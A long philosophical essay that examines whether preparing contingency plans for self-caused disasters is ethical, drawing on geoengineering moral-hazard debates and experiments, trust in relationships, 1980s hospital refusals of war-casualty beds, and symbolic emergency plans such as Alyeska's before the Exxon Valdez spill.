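Gardiner agrees that cutting emissions is the best policy and that the record is dismal, but he doubts that such deep pessimism is warranted. The argument depends on politics being so broken that emission cuts, clean energy and help for the victims all have no realistic chance. In that case, it is unclear why a modest, responsible research programme would be the one good policy to get through. Politicians who could be trusted with such a programme could perhaps also be trusted with a carbon tax.

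Gardiner also asks what it would mean for people to have a duty to research geoengineering while they refuse every better option, and suspects a kind of "moral schizophrenia". This part of the objection seems weaker, because a government that breaks its duty to cut emissions can still have a contrary-to-duty obligation to limit the damage. Gardiner can fairly say, though, that the government earns very little credit for meeting this lesser duty.

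A different problem is that the argument treats the chance of having to choose between catastrophe and geoengineering as fixed. If research makes governments less willing to cut emissions, it helps to bring about the emergency that was supposed to justify it. Gardiner calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Whether this would happen is an empirical question, which several experiments have partly tested.

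The emergency also hasn't arrived, so there is still time to prevent it. You would pull a drowning toddler out of a pond without asking how he got there, but if you are only worried that a toddler might fall in one day, you can build a wall around the pond. Gardiner's suggestions for prevention include a crash programme to make clean energy very cheap by 2030, which might succeed even if governments never agree to limit emissions directly.

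Even people who are sure the emergency will come have other ways to prepare. They could stockpile solar panels for rapid use, or set up an international programme for climate refugees. Both measures have the advantage that nobody considers them evil. The economist Thomas Schelling also wondered whether there was much point in designing a technology fifty years before anybody would use it, since so much else would have changed by then.

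None of this shows that research is wrong. A government could pay for both a refugee programme and geoengineering research, just as the laboratory could buy both seals and antidotes. The alternatives count against research only if research takes money or attention from them. They do show that the argument's last step is too narrow, because a government can prepare for the emergency without studying sulphates.

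### Who is "we"?

The argument for preparing solar geoengineering is that we have failed to cut emissions and may face a terrible choice, so we should have the technology ready. "We" here probably refers to different people, born decades apart, since those who failed to cut emissions are unlikely to be the ones who have to choose. Gardiner thinks there is an important moral difference between preparing for an emergency and preparing for one that your own moral failure will bring about.

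In his view, that difference means that the people who cause the emergency owe the others far more than research. If you put someone in a terrible position, you have to do more than offer her an evil way out; you have to help her find a better one and compensate her for any losses it brings. If future generations have to geoengineer because of today's emissions, we might owe them a very large compensation fund, or something close to a global safety net. We might even have to try risky geoengineering on ourselves, so that we bear the danger instead of them.

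The debt is larger if the people who caused the problem were counting on somebody else to fix it. In one of Gardiner's examples, a parent lets a child climb into a pond and doesn't help when she starts to drown, knowing that a bystander will jump in. The parent is young but doesn't want muddy shoes, while the bystander is old, much further away and might have a heart attack. A generation that kept burning coal because its grandchildren would know how to cool the planet would be behaving in much the same way, and would be exploiting its own wrongdoing in the sense condemned in the previous section.

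*Geoengineering*, a philosophy course handout, illustrates the objection with a man whose toilet leaks into his neighbour's house. He has no plans to mend it but has designed a lemon-scented spray to cover the smell. The spray is insulting partly because he could call a plumber and partly because it does so little. If the sewage carried cholera and he had developed a vaccine, the neighbour would want both the vaccine and a mended toilet. The example is good evidence that he owes her more than the spray, but it gives him no reason to withhold a remedy that works.

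### The moral stain of a lesser evil

The middle step of the argument assumes that people should choose the lesser of two evils, which usually sounds like common sense. Most people think it right to lie to a Nazi who asks whether you are hiding Jews, though Kant held that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer at the door. But Gardiner points out that fewer people would kill their own innocent grandmother to prevent some great evil. Some acts may be what the philosopher Bernard Williams called "unthinkable", meaning that a decent person wouldn't even consider them.

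Planning itself could be unthinkable in this way. Gardiner imagines a family that expects climate chaos and decides that fighting for survival would be better than starving. It takes the children out of school, teaches them combat and builds a fortified camp in the woods. Gardiner thinks this would be an unacceptable evasion of responsibility while there is still time to prevent the chaos, and that the Arm the Future argument may have the same flaw. But his example proves less than it seems to, because the family has given up on prevention altogether and is preparing to fight the neighbours. There would be little to object to if it stored some drinking water and kept campaigning for emission cuts.

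Gardiner has a subtler worry about people who are right to choose the lesser evil. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, the Nazis make a mother choose which of her two children will live, and tell her that both will die if she refuses. She saves her son, and eventually kills herself. You might think she did nothing wrong and should not have felt guilty. Or you might think her choice was defensible but still ruined her life, morally as well as emotionally. Gardiner calls this second possibility a "marring evil", though he accepts that many philosophers deny such a thing exists.

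Geoengineering could be a marring evil because it might harm different people from those it saves. If it changed rainfall and caused a famine in a country that would otherwise have escaped one, whoever ordered the spraying would have killed people, even if far more would have died without it. If such choices do leave a stain, forcing someone else to make one is a serious wrong. This strengthens the case against today's emitters, but it doesn't show that the people who face the choice should let the catastrophe happen.

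Finally, Gardiner is suspicious of how well the argument suits the people making it. He calls climate change a "perfect moral storm" because the harms from emissions fall largely on other countries and later generations, who can't hold the emitters to account, and because our theories of what we owe such people are inadequate. Rich people alive today therefore have a strong motive to accept weak arguments for carrying on as they are, so an argument that requires them only to fund research deserves extra scrutiny.

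The argument's convenience is a good reason to check its premises but not to reject them, since a convenient argument can still be sound. Refusing to fund the research would also be convenient, because it costs nothing and most of the people who refuse will die before anyone needs the results.

### Freiman's reply

In *Picking Our Poison* (2022), the philosopher Christopher Freiman argues only that if people must choose between catastrophic environmental harm and geoengineering, and geoengineering is less harmful, they ought to geoengineer. He is answering Gardiner's suggestion that geoengineering might be wrong even then.

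Freiman isn't persuaded that geoengineering is unthinkable, because people need to know the risks of doing without it. Cautious geoengineering might have terrible effects that nobody foresees, but so might the climate change it is meant to limit. The danger of unforeseen effects therefore can't rule out geoengineering without also ruling out the decision to do without it.

He also argues that the people preparing the remedy need not be the people at fault. A scientist might spend years campaigning for emission cuts, see that she will probably lose, and study geoengineering as a backup. Her research seems blameless, like that of the doctor who stocks antidotes because she can't close the laboratory. The point is strong because using the word "we" obscures her position, just as it obscures that of future generations. An oil company that paid for the same research would be harder to excuse,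 even if its scientists ran identical experiments.

On the moral stain, Freiman cites the philosopher Christopher Preston, who suggests that our failure to cut emissions may already have done the moral damage. Geoengineering might then be a serious attempt to make amends. This depends on whether the emitters also cut their emissions, since a man who filters his neighbour's water so that he can go on polluting her well probably isn't making amends.

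Freiman's limited claim seems right, and Gardiner needn't reject most of it, since his account of a marring evil is about people whose choices are justified. If spraying would kill a million people and not spraying would kill ten million, it is hard to see how the extra nine million would benefit from everyone else avoiding guilt. But Freiman's claim is about what people should do once they have no better option, whereas the Arm the Future argument is about what to do now, when they have several.

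Three of Gardiner's points therefore hold. First, the emitters would still owe much more than research. Freiman comes close to this when he cites Eric Mack's example of a freezing hiker, who may break into an empty cabin but has to pay the owner for the damage. In the climate case, whoever benefits from the cooling would owe something to those it harms, and the emitters would owe something to everybody who needed the cooling. Second, there are other ways to prepare. Third, Freiman's claim leaves open whether research would make the forced choice more likely.

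He considers the worry that researchers will overstate the benefits of geoengineering and so weaken the case for other policies. He finds it plausible but not decisive, because people who work on any response to climate change tend to oversell it. This answer is weak because the effects of overselling differ. Overselling solar panels may lead to too many solar panels, while overselling geoengineering may lead to too few emission cuts, even though both sides think cutting emissions is the better policy.

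### Do people cut emissions less when they hear about it?

Researchers have tested this mainly by telling some people about solar geoengineering and seeing whether they then do less about their emissions. In the German experiment mentioned earlier, Merk and colleagues (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, gave 658 people €10 each to keep or spend on carbon offsets. Each offset cost €1 and would prevent 50 kg of carbon dioxide emissions. People who had read only about climate change bought an average of 4 offsets, those who had also read about sulphate particles bought 4.59, and those who had read a longer text about climate change bought 4.22. These differences could easily have arisen by chance. After adjusting for people's attitudes and backgrounds, Merk and colleagues estimated that reading about the particles led people to buy about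 0.8 more offsets, a statistically significant effect.

Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, asked 1,571 Americans how they would vote on a hypothetical national carbon tax costing the average person $10 a month. Support was 65.5% among people who had heard nothing about geoengineering and 68.7% among those who had. The unadjusted difference was not statistically significant, but it grew slightly and became significant after adjustment. The increase came from people with egalitarian or communitarian views, while support hardly differed among those who favoured hierarchy or individualism.

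I would not put much weight on either adjustment.

Both teams asked about some of the attitudes only after handing out the information, which may have changed them. Adjusting for those attitudes can then distort the information's estimated effect. The unadjusted figures are safer, and they show no clear change in either direction.

People might also give greener answers if they guess what a study is about. In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) therefore hid their purpose from 2,284 Americans by mixing the climate questions with others on abortion and gene editing. One group read about solar geoengineering, another about ordinary ways to cut emissions, and a third about racism. Everyone could then give away up to 30 pence they had earned, click on a petition and state their views. Reading about geoengineering had no statistically significant effect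 on any of the five outcomes.

| Experiment | Measure | Not told about geoengineering | Told about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merk and colleagues | Offsets bought with €10 | 4.00 | 4.59 |
| Cherry and colleagues | Would vote for a carbon tax | 65.5% | 68.7% |
| Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo | Gave to a climate charity | 14.8% | 15.4% |
| Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo | Support for a carbon tax, from 1 to 5 | 3.80 | 3.71 |

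Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also calculated that they could rule out a change of five percentage points or more in the share of people who donated. But only about 15% of people gave to the climate charity, so a fall of four points, which they could not rule out, would have meant losing more than a quarter of the donors.

In one of their comparisons, people who had read about ordinary emission cuts rated their intention to reduce their own emissions at 3.45 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 for those who had read about geoengineering. By a rough calculation from the published averages, chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 200 comparisons. Reading about geoengineering probably didn't weaken anyone's intention, since people who had read about racism scored only 3.29. But if newspapers covered geoengineering instead of emission cuts, readers might get less encouragement to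 reduce their own emissions.

Other results are mixed. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo mention a 2019 American study in which reading about geoengineering reduced support for cutting emissions. According to Cherry and colleagues, this happened when the text presented geoengineering as a major solution. Merk and Wagner ran a much larger experiment, with about 340,000 people on Facebook, and found little or no effect on support for an environmental charity unless the message or the messenger was extreme.

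Wagner and Zizzamia think the prospect of geoengineering could instead make people keener to cut emissions, which they call an "inverse moral hazard". People might decide that geoengineering won't work, that it is crazy and immoral, or that things must be very bad if scientists are considering it. Merk's team found some support for the last idea, since 42% of those who had read about the particles said they were more alarmed about climate change and only 3% said they were less alarmed. But people whose alarm hadn't changed also bought more offsets, so alarm can't be the whole explanation.

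These are reactions to a technology that sounds frightening and may not work. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026) tested what happens as it improves, using a game in which players decide how much to contribute to preventing climate damage. Having geoengineering available generally made players contribute more. But their contributions fell as it became more effective and more certain, and the players who stood to gain most from it tended to cut back.

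This matters because research is supposed to make geoengineering more effective and more certain. Surveys that find no moral hazard today may not predict how people would respond to a technology that has passed its trials. A more effective remedy can also make up for a larger loss of prevention, as the break-even condition for the laboratory showed, so the worst outcome would be for people to believe it works much better than it does.

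### Governments and firms

Merk and colleagues say their results don't show how policymakers or interest groups would behave. A minister setting a national emissions target is in a very different position from a German with €10 to spend. Public opinion matters to governments, but it doesn't bind them. Although about two-thirds of the Americans in the carbon-tax survey supported the tax, Congress had not passed one.

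*Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022) describes the experiment that comes closest to a study of governments. Players in a group could lose their money in a simulated climate disaster unless they contributed enough to prevent it. One player, the "policymaker", decided whether to use geoengineering, and the rest were "citizens". The citizens kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering, but the policymakers expected them to stop and so avoided it, even though using it would have left everybody better off.

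So fear of moral hazard can do harm even where no moral hazard exists. But we can't infer from the game how real governments would act, because the policymakers in it had no oil industry to please and no election to win. The researchers also set the chance that geoengineering would succeed, but nobody knows the real chance.

Firms have a more obvious motive. A coal company can tell politicians that geoengineering makes a carbon tax unnecessary, whether or not the company believes in geoengineering. In *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, Gernot Wagner calls the crowding-out effect "clearly real" and expects vested interests to exploit it. He still supports the research and thinks none of this is an excuse to avoid it.

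Researchers could test his claim by checking whether companies cite geoengineering when they lobby against emission limits, or whether governments weaken their targets after paying for research. But a government that has already given up on its targets may fund geoengineering for that reason, so the weaker targets wouldn't necessarily be a result of the research. Emissions rose by almost 30% in the years before Crutzen's article, when hardly anyone in politics was considering geoengineering, so governments evidently don't need it as an excuse to do too little, though they might still use it as one.

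The prospect of geoengineering could lead other countries to cut their emissions either more or less. Freiman notes that a country badly hurt by climate change might start geoengineering on its own and put others at risk. Countries with less to fear from warming might then cut their emissions to prevent this. The contingency plan would have helped in an unusual way, by making other countries afraid that it would be used.

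### Adaptation and the state of research

Environmentalists have made this kind of objection to technical remedies for decades. Wagner and Zizzamia trace the term "technological fix" to the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who suggested in 1966 that nuclear-powered desalination could end water shortages without anyone using less water. He expected critics to call this short-sighted and even immoral. He defended such fixes as a way to buy time, and many people now make the same argument for geoengineering.

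Adaptation to climate change, such as building sea walls or planting crops that survive drought, once met the same objection. In his 1992 book *Earth in the Balance*, Al Gore described the belief that people could adapt to almost anything as a kind of laziness. In 2015 the Paris Agreement made adaptation a global goal alongside limiting warming. Gardiner himself considers adaptation a necessary policy and worries that geoengineering research will distract governments from it.

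That history suggests that a possible loss of motivation to cut emissions isn't a good enough reason to leave people unprotected from a danger that has become partly unavoidable. It doesn't prove that the early critics were wrong about the side effects, because nobody knows how much faster countries would have cut emissions if they had refused to discuss sea walls. Geoengineering is also harder to defend than adaptation, because particles in the stratosphere would affect everyone, including people who had voted against them, while a sea wall mostly affects the people near it.

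Research on geoengineering has progressed more slowly than the debate about it. Harvard scientists planned a small outdoor experiment and met strong opposition when they tried to begin in Sweden. *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, defended the experiment as physically harmless and argued that blocking such work increases the risks. Harvard abandoned the project in 2024. The following year, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced funding for research that included some small outdoor trials. In March 2026, Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy still described solar geoengineering as something people are exploring.

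Andrews and colleagues report that in 2022 a company called Make Sunsets attempted solar geoengineering without authorisation and without waiting for the research. The attempt was probably too small to have any noticeable effect on the climate, but the company began selling "cooling credits" to pay for larger ones. Critics of geoengineering feared that people would rely on it instead of cutting their emissions, and the company earns more if its customers do so.

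## What a contingency plan tells the people at risk

Suppose the laboratory delivers an evacuation map to every home in the town. Its staff stay as careful as before, and the antidotes work. A resident might still object to the map because she takes it to mean that the laboratory expects to fail her. Her complaint is about what the plan expresses, so evidence that the plan saves lives doesn't fully answer it.

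### Abby's dinner and Bianca's prenup

In *Trust and Contingency Plans* (2022), the philosopher Lee-Ann Chae argues that some plans damage the relationships they are meant to protect. Her argument concerns a narrow kind of plan, in which one person sets a penalty in case the other lets them down.

In one of Chae's examples, Andy, who is often late, promises his friend Abby that he will be on time for dinner. Abby smiles and tells him that if he is late, he is paying. Chae calls this a "paternalistic" plan because its main purpose is to make Andy keep his word. A "Plan B" is meant to protect the planner if the other person breaks their word. Bianca, for instance, asks her fiancé Ben to sign an agreement to pay her $1 million if he is unfaithful.

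Andy and Ben are both hurt, and Chae thinks they may be right to be. Abby does not see Andy as someone who will do what he promised. She treats his promise as one more piece of evidence to weigh against his record of lateness. Chae, following Marušić, holds that someone who sincerely promises to do something is offering to settle whether he will do it, and that trusting him means accepting the offer. Bianca's fault is different, because she separates her own well-being from Ben's and arranges to come out ahead if the marriage fails. Chae thinks either fault is enough to undermine the trust that the planner wants.

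Even if Andy arrives on time and Ben is always faithful, the plans have already done damage, because Abby and Bianca have stopped relating to them as people they trust. Chae says that such plans "cast a moral shadow" on the present. She imagines Betty riding a bus and idly wondering what she would do if the other passengers were out to get her. Betty picks an exit and notices that her umbrella would make a weapon. When the next passenger gets on and stands in the aisle, Betty sees someone blocking her escape. Chae thinks carrying a gun for self-defence has a similar effect on a larger scale, because the owner has to spot an attacker before he gets close and so starts to see strangers as threats.

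One obvious objection is that Abby has only given Andy another reason to be punctual. Another is that if people must never doubt a friend, they can't notice that he keeps letting them down. Chae admits that the second objection is hard to answer. She replies that trust comes in degrees, and that considering whether a friend might fail can be compatible with trust when the situation is new or particularly risky. This is a large concession if her argument is applied to a laboratory, where risk is the only reason to plan.

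### Does the town trust the laboratory?

Chae thinks that strangers trust each other all the time. People in a lift, for example, don't worry that someone will steal their lunch. Residents who sleep half a mile from a dangerous agent without thinking about the seals seem to trust the laboratory in much the same way. But in Chae's account, trust also involves believing that the other party will do the right thing partly for your sake. Residents might believe this of a director who lives on their street, but expect the company that employs her to behave well only because inspectors visit and fines are high. If so, they never trusted the company in Chae's sense, and the map can't be a betrayal of that trust.

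Even if the townspeople do trust the laboratory, the roles differ from those in Chae's examples, where the person who fears a betrayal makes the plan. The town would be in that position if it bought the antidotes, but it would impose no penalty and gain nothing from the laboratory's failure. If the laboratory buys them, the party that might betray the trust is preparing for the betrayal, as if Ben had opened a savings account to compensate Bianca for his future affairs. Whether or not Ben is guilty of bad faith in predicting his own failure, Bianca has reason to be alarmed that he predicts it.

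Ben's savings account is alarming because he can choose to be faithful, whereas a release can happen even at a careful laboratory. Couples write wills without suggesting that either of them plans to die. Stocking antidotes is like writing a will if the director is worried about accidents, but like opening Ben's savings account if she expects to cancel the inspections. The residents can't tell her reason by looking at the boxes, so she ought to explain it to them.

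Much also depends on what the laboratory has promised. Chae describes another couple, Pete and Pat, who agree on how they would divide their property if they divorced. She finds this milder than Bianca's demand, because neither is threatening the other, and leaves open whether it is consistent with trust. That may depend on whether they vow to love each other all their lives or to try their best to. Similarly, a laboratory that has told the town there will never be a release undermines that assurance by buying antidotes, while one that has promised to take every reasonable precaution does not. The first laboratory's mistake was its promise, which nobody could honestly make about an agent with a 2% chance of escaping each year.

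Pete and Pat also suggest that the laboratory and the council should write the plan together. If they jointly decide where the buses will go and who gets the first doses, the residents are less likely to feel managed. The plan's contents also matter. A plan that reserves the first doses for the managers' families, or puts denying liability ahead of calling an ambulance, separates the laboratory's fortunes from the town's in the way Chae objects to.

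On Chae's view, keeping the plan secret wouldn't remove the fault, since Betty is at fault even though her fellow passengers know nothing about her escape route. Secrecy would also add deception and make the plan much less useful, because people can't follow a map they have never seen. The laboratory may have good reason to keep a few details secret, such as where it stores the antidotes, but hiding the whole plan would be worse than having it.

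The map will probably make some residents trust the laboratory less. Unlike Betty, who sees danger in harmless passengers, these residents would be noticing a real danger. If they trusted the laboratory more than it deserved, losing some of that trust is not a harm the laboratory should try to prevent.

### The doctors who would not sign

In the early 1980s, some American hospitals refused to reserve beds for wounded soldiers under the Civilian-Military Contingency Hospital System, partly because they worried that the scheme would make war more likely. They also had an objection that did not depend on that effect. In September 1981 the medical staff of Contra Costa County Hospital in California wrote to the Pentagon that taking part "would offer tacit approval for the planning of a nuclear war". The letter appears in *Making the Unthinkable Appear Routine* (Flower and Jacob, 1982), an article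 by two campaigners against the scheme. Coleman records that Mary's Help Hospital in Daly City, which had signed up and then withdrew, said it did not want to deceive the public into thinking that doctors could respond effectively to a thermonuclear attack.

Their argument can be put like this:

1. A large war overseas could become nuclear.
2. Doctors could do very little for the casualties of a nuclear war.
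3. A hospital that reserves beds for such a war gives the public the impression that doctors could cope with it.
4. Doctors should not give the public false impressions about whether medicine could cope with a catastrophe.
5. So hospitals should not reserve the beds.

Defense officials had conceded the first premise, that a war could escalate to the use of nuclear weapons, and one official, John Moxley, wrote that planners had to take that possibility into account. The army's supporters at AUSA pointed out that nobody had used nuclear weapons in any of the hundreds of conflicts since 1945. This is a fair reply to the Sisters of Mercy, who thought escalation inevitable, but the argument depends only on escalation being a real possibility.

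Some opponents even suspected that the scheme was really a plan for nuclear war. Flower and Jacob point to 11 severe burn cases in the department's list of 100 likely injuries and diseases, which they say could well be radiation victims. This is weak evidence because conventional weapons also cause burns and blast injuries, as a defense official replied in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to Synapse.

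*The Medical Consequences of Radiation Accidents and Nuclear War* (1982), a position paper by the American College of Physicians, provides the best evidence for the second premise. It cites a government study in which a one-megaton bomb explodes over Detroit, killing 250,000 people and injuring 500,000. No more than 5,000 of the 18,000 hospital beds in and around the city would remain relatively undamaged, which is at most one bed for every 100 injured people. The paper also describes one patient, a 22-year-old with third-degree burns over 85% of his body. He received 281 units of plasma and had six operations in a special burns unit, and he died on the 33rd day.

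But the bomb in that study fell on an American city, while the hospital scheme was for soldiers wounded overseas, who would be flown home to intact hospitals. *The Family Physician and Nuclear War* (1982), a paper on plans to reduce the effects of a nuclear attack on Americans, explicitly excludes the scheme insofar as it dealt only with military casualties from abroad. A tactical nuclear war in Europe would still have overwhelmed 50,000 beds. William Lambert, a deputy director of the scheme, told a *Boston Globe* reporter that the casualty rate would be so high that it "defies rational planning" (quoted in von Hoffman, *Planning for the unthinkable*, 1981). So the premise is true of the worst war that might have happened, but probably not of the one the department said it was planning for.

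The third premise is about what people would infer from the beds. The Harvard Crimson's *Pentagon Health Plan*, a brief report on the Stanford University Hospital board's decision not to take part, described the beds as being for "a limited nuclear or conventional war", despite the officials' denials. At least some readers therefore got the impression that worried the refusers. The refusers may have helped create that impression, since they had spent months linking the scheme to nuclear war.

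John Quinn, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, was more careful. In a statement that Coleman quotes, he urged Catholic hospitals to oppose the scheme *if* it rested on the illusion that there could be an effective medical response to nuclear war. This suggests a third option besides refusing or joining quietly. A hospital could have reserved the beds and announced publicly that they would be of little use in a nuclear war. This would have corrected the false impression while keeping the beds for the soldiers. It would not have satisfied people such as Flower and Jacob, who also objected to preparing for conventional wars and criticised Physicians for Social Responsibility, the doctors' group that led much of the opposition, for objecting only to nuclear war.

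### Abandoning the wounded

The army replied that refusing would hurt the patients. General William Winkler, a doctor who commanded the army's medical centre in San Francisco, told Mary's Help that soldiers don't choose their wars, just as firemen don't choose their fires, and that the day a fire starts is too late to start planning. AUSA made the point more bluntly in a headline about soldiers' lives being "held hostage".

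Medical ethics gives this reply some support. In *Warfare*, Victor Sidel (1995) reports wide agreement that opposing a war does not permit doctors to refuse care to victims they can treat, and that giving this care does not imply support for the war. If a surgeon can operate on a soldier without approving of the war, it is hard to see why reserving a bed for that soldier must express approval. The refusers could answer that reserving a bed in peacetime, unlike operating on a soldier later, is part of preparing for war.

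Those who refused to plan could also say that they would treat any soldier who arrived at the door. But a hospital that has made no plans may not be able to treat 80 soldiers at once, so refusing to plan is closer to refusing to treat than it looks. The harm from the refusals would have depended on how many other hospitals signed up. By March 1982, according to Synapse, 433 hospitals had pledged nearly 36,000 of the 50,000 beds.

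Physicians for Social Responsibility denied that the military needed another 50,000 beds. It counted 112,000 already available to the armed forces, while the department counted 18,000. By its count, the additional beds would have brought the total above the 153,000 casualties of the entire Vietnam War. That comparison is weaker than it seems, because the department expected a short war with a higher casualty rate than any before it.

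The reply also overlooks that a hospital could abandon patients by joining as well as by refusing, because patients were already in the beds. Flower and Jacob note that the department was asking for beds that were "normally occupied", and hospitals would have discharged civilians with less critical conditions to make room. At a hearing in Oakland, a patient at a county hospital complained that the government was coming to take "our only beds". Public hospitals were often the only ones that would treat poor patients, so some of the people sent home might have been unable to get care elsewhere.

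"Hostage" better describes a much older proposal. In the late 1930s John Ryle, a professor of medicine at Cambridge, suggested that doctors withhold all their services from the armed forces before and during a war, from examining recruits to running hospitals. Sidel quotes his hope that this would make war "almost unthinkable". Like a hostage-taker, Ryle meant to put pressure on governments, in his case by denying soldiers care. His strategy would also need nearly every doctor to join. If only a few did, some soldiers would die for lack of treatment and the war would go on as before.

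The town's doctor is in an easier position than the hospitals were. If the laboratory asks her to help with its plan, she can agree on the condition that she is free to tell residents how many casualties her clinic could treat. If the laboratory refuses, she has good reason to suspect that it wants her endorsement more than her help.

### Plans that would not work

The American College of Physicians wanted doctors to train for reactor accidents and recommended that health departments test their emergency units with "dry runs". In the same paper, it called medical planning for nuclear war futile. People cause both kinds of disaster, so the College evidently objected to preparation that could not work, not to all preparation for disasters that people bring on themselves. Physicians for Social Responsibility still takes this view of nuclear war in *Nuclear Disarmament*: "We can't prepare for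 nuclear war, we must prevent it."

"Futile" may be too strong. *Justification for a Nuclear Global Health Workforce*, a more recent paper, argues that even a catastrophic nuclear war would leave an extraordinary number of survivors with burns, other injuries and radiation sickness, and that almost none of them would get medical care or even pain relief. A plan that was hopelessly inadequate for the survivors as a whole might still get morphine to some of them. It would deceive people only if somebody claimed it was adequate. In 1983 the California Medical Association resolved to help the state plan for the medical consequences of "limited or all-out nuclear war", according to Fort Freedom's *California Medical Association on Nuclear War Preparedness* (1983), a text by an opponent of the refusers.

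In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke calls some contingency plans "fantasy documents". These are plans for disasters that nobody has the experience or knowledge to control, and they serve mainly to persuade the public and regulators that someone is in control. The people who write them are not necessarily lying. They often assume that a much larger problem can be handled like a familiar one, for example that an enormous oil spill can be cleaned up with the same methods as a small one and more boats.

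Oil spills in Alaska are one of Clarke's main cases. Alyeska, a consortium of oil companies, ran the terminal where tankers loaded in Prince William Sound. Its state-approved response plan included a scenario for a spill of 200,000 barrels, which Alyeska considered highly unlikely, and a commitment to get equipment to a spill within five hours. On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef and spilled roughly 260,000 barrels. Alyeska's response barge was out of service for repairs, and crews had to load its equipment before setting out. They took more than twice the promised five hours to reach the ship. The sea stayed fairly calm for almost three days, but there was far too little equipment to take advantage of it. Then a storm spread the oil, and crews eventually recovered only a small part of it.

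The missing barge was ordinary negligence, and a barge that arrived on time would have helped. Clarke's criticism is more fundamental, because nobody had ever recovered most of the oil from so large a spill in open water. Even if Alyeska had kept all its equipment ready, it would still have promised far more in its plan than anyone could do. But a good plan can fail through bad luck, so failure alone doesn't prove that a plan was symbolic.

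Officials can also know that a plan is inadequate and avoid saying so openly. The Wellcome Collection, a British museum and library of medical history, recounts that officials admitted in a 1958 booklet on the hydrogen bomb that an attack would injure far more people than even an expanded hospital service could treat. By the 1980s the Home Office was making a similar admission in confidential guidance to the police. In 1982 Michael Prophet of the health department told a meeting at the Royal College of Physicians that planners could not assume the very worst would happen. This was reasonable, since people who plan only for the worst may neglect smaller disasters in which they could save many lives. But the public also needed to know how bad an attack the plan could handle.

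### How to tell a working plan from a symbolic one

The easiest thing to check is whether the resources listed in the plan are available. Alyeska's plan listed a barge that was not ready for use. The laboratory's plan might list 1,000 doses, 400 of them out of date, and buses that the bus company has also promised to the school. An inspector can discover these problems in an afternoon by asking to see the doses and calling the bus company.

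It is harder to tell whether the parts will work together, so somebody has to test them. Suppose 90% of residents would hear the siren, 80% of those would reach a clinic in time, and the antidote would save 70% of the people who did. The plan would then prevent about 50% of the deaths (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5). If a drill at three in the morning shows that only 45% of residents hear the siren, the plan would prevent about 25%. By the break-even condition for the laboratory, the plan is then worth having only if the yearly chance of a release stays below about 2.7%, rather than 4%. The drill should also be unannounced, because an announced drill mostly shows how well staff perform when they have time to prepare.

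The people who wrote the plan should not be the only ones to judge it. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, reviewed the hospital scheme. GAO's *Implementation of a Civilian-Military Contingency Hospital System Should Be Suspended* (1979) found basic problems with the report on which the Defense Department planned to base the scheme. In a later review, GAO welcomed some changes but found that the department still hadn't settled how many civilian beds and staff would be available. The department wanted to settle this during implementation. Outside review is much more useful when the reviewer can stop something, as a regulator can when an operator needs an approved emergency plan to keep its licence. Even so, GAO's findings were public, and Physicians for Social Responsibility used them against the scheme.

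A working plan should also state when it will no longer be enough. The laboratory might tell residents that its plan can handle 400 casualties, and that in a larger release the hospital will treat children first and everyone else should stay indoors. This is probably the most revealing sign of a working plan, because an operator that wants a plan only for reassurance has every reason to omit the limit. Every plan has a limit, so if the laboratory gives none, either it hasn't looked for one or it doesn't want people to know.

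The hospital scheme shows that the same plan can be workable for one kind of war and symbolic for another. Hospitals had pledged tens of thousands of beds, and the standard agreement required them to take part in a yearly exercise, although the auditors had doubts about staffing. The scheme would probably have saved many soldiers in a conventional war. But one of its directors doubted that anyone could plan for a nuclear war at all, and people had to learn of that doubt from a newspaper.

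### What publicity does

A published plan alerts people to a danger they may not have known about. Flower and Jacob say that opposition to the hospital scheme in the San Francisco area was massive whenever the public got to examine it. They were organising that opposition, so they may exaggerate, but they give examples. At San Francisco General Hospital, an administrator who was about to sign backed down after media attention and a rally of almost 100 people. The department had predicted that the public would be enthusiastic and supplied hospitals with a press release, but according to Flower and Jacob, no hospital on the West Coast chose to announce that it had joined.

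The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor suggests that silence can frighten people, although an operator might keep its plan private to avoid frightening them. The American College of Physicians recounts that press reports conflicted and patients trusted neither the industry nor the government, so they called their doctors, who didn't know enough about radiation to advise them. Studies found that the number of people near the reactor who used sleeping pills rose by 113%. The College thought that educating the public beforehand might reduce this kind of distress, though it had no trial to prove it.

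Publicity becomes a problem when the planner treats it as consent. Critics of the hospital scheme complained that nobody had consulted the people it would affect. Synapse reports that the Defense Department replied by citing press coverage, the auditors' investigations and a 1979 presentation to Congress. These are good evidence that the scheme was not secret, but they don't show that the patients had agreed to it. When the department presented the scheme to San Francisco area hospitals in February 1981, it invited the administrators but not the workers or the patients, according to Flower and Jacob.

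An evacuation map shows residents only which way to run. To consent to the risk, they would also need to know how likely a release is and how many people would die despite the antidotes, and they would need some way to refuse. Moving away is a poor option for a family whose house lost much of its value when the map arrived. Yet after a release, the laboratory's director could point to the map and claim, in the same way, that everyone knew the risk and chose to stay. If she wants to know whether the residents consent, she could ask the council to hold a vote on whether the laboratory may stay, and agree to close it if she loses.

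## The comparison with insurance

A director whose evacuation map has alarmed the town might ask the residents to think of it as insurance. People insure their houses every year without alarming anybody. Her argument would run as follows:

1. Someone who buys fire insurance doesn't want a fire and needn't believe that there will be one.
2. Buying it is prudent, and nobody thinks worse of her for it.
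3. Preparing for a disaster one might cause is like buying fire insurance.
4. So preparing for such a disaster is prudent too, and nobody should think worse of the planner.

The comparison rightly starts from the point that a disaster can be worth preparing for even if it may never happen, which people sometimes forget. In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström warns of a substantial risk that AI will wipe out humanity within about a decade. Critics accuse him of saying that it will happen. He finds it strange that science professors confuse the two claims, when people with far less education understand why anyone would insure against a fire that may never come.

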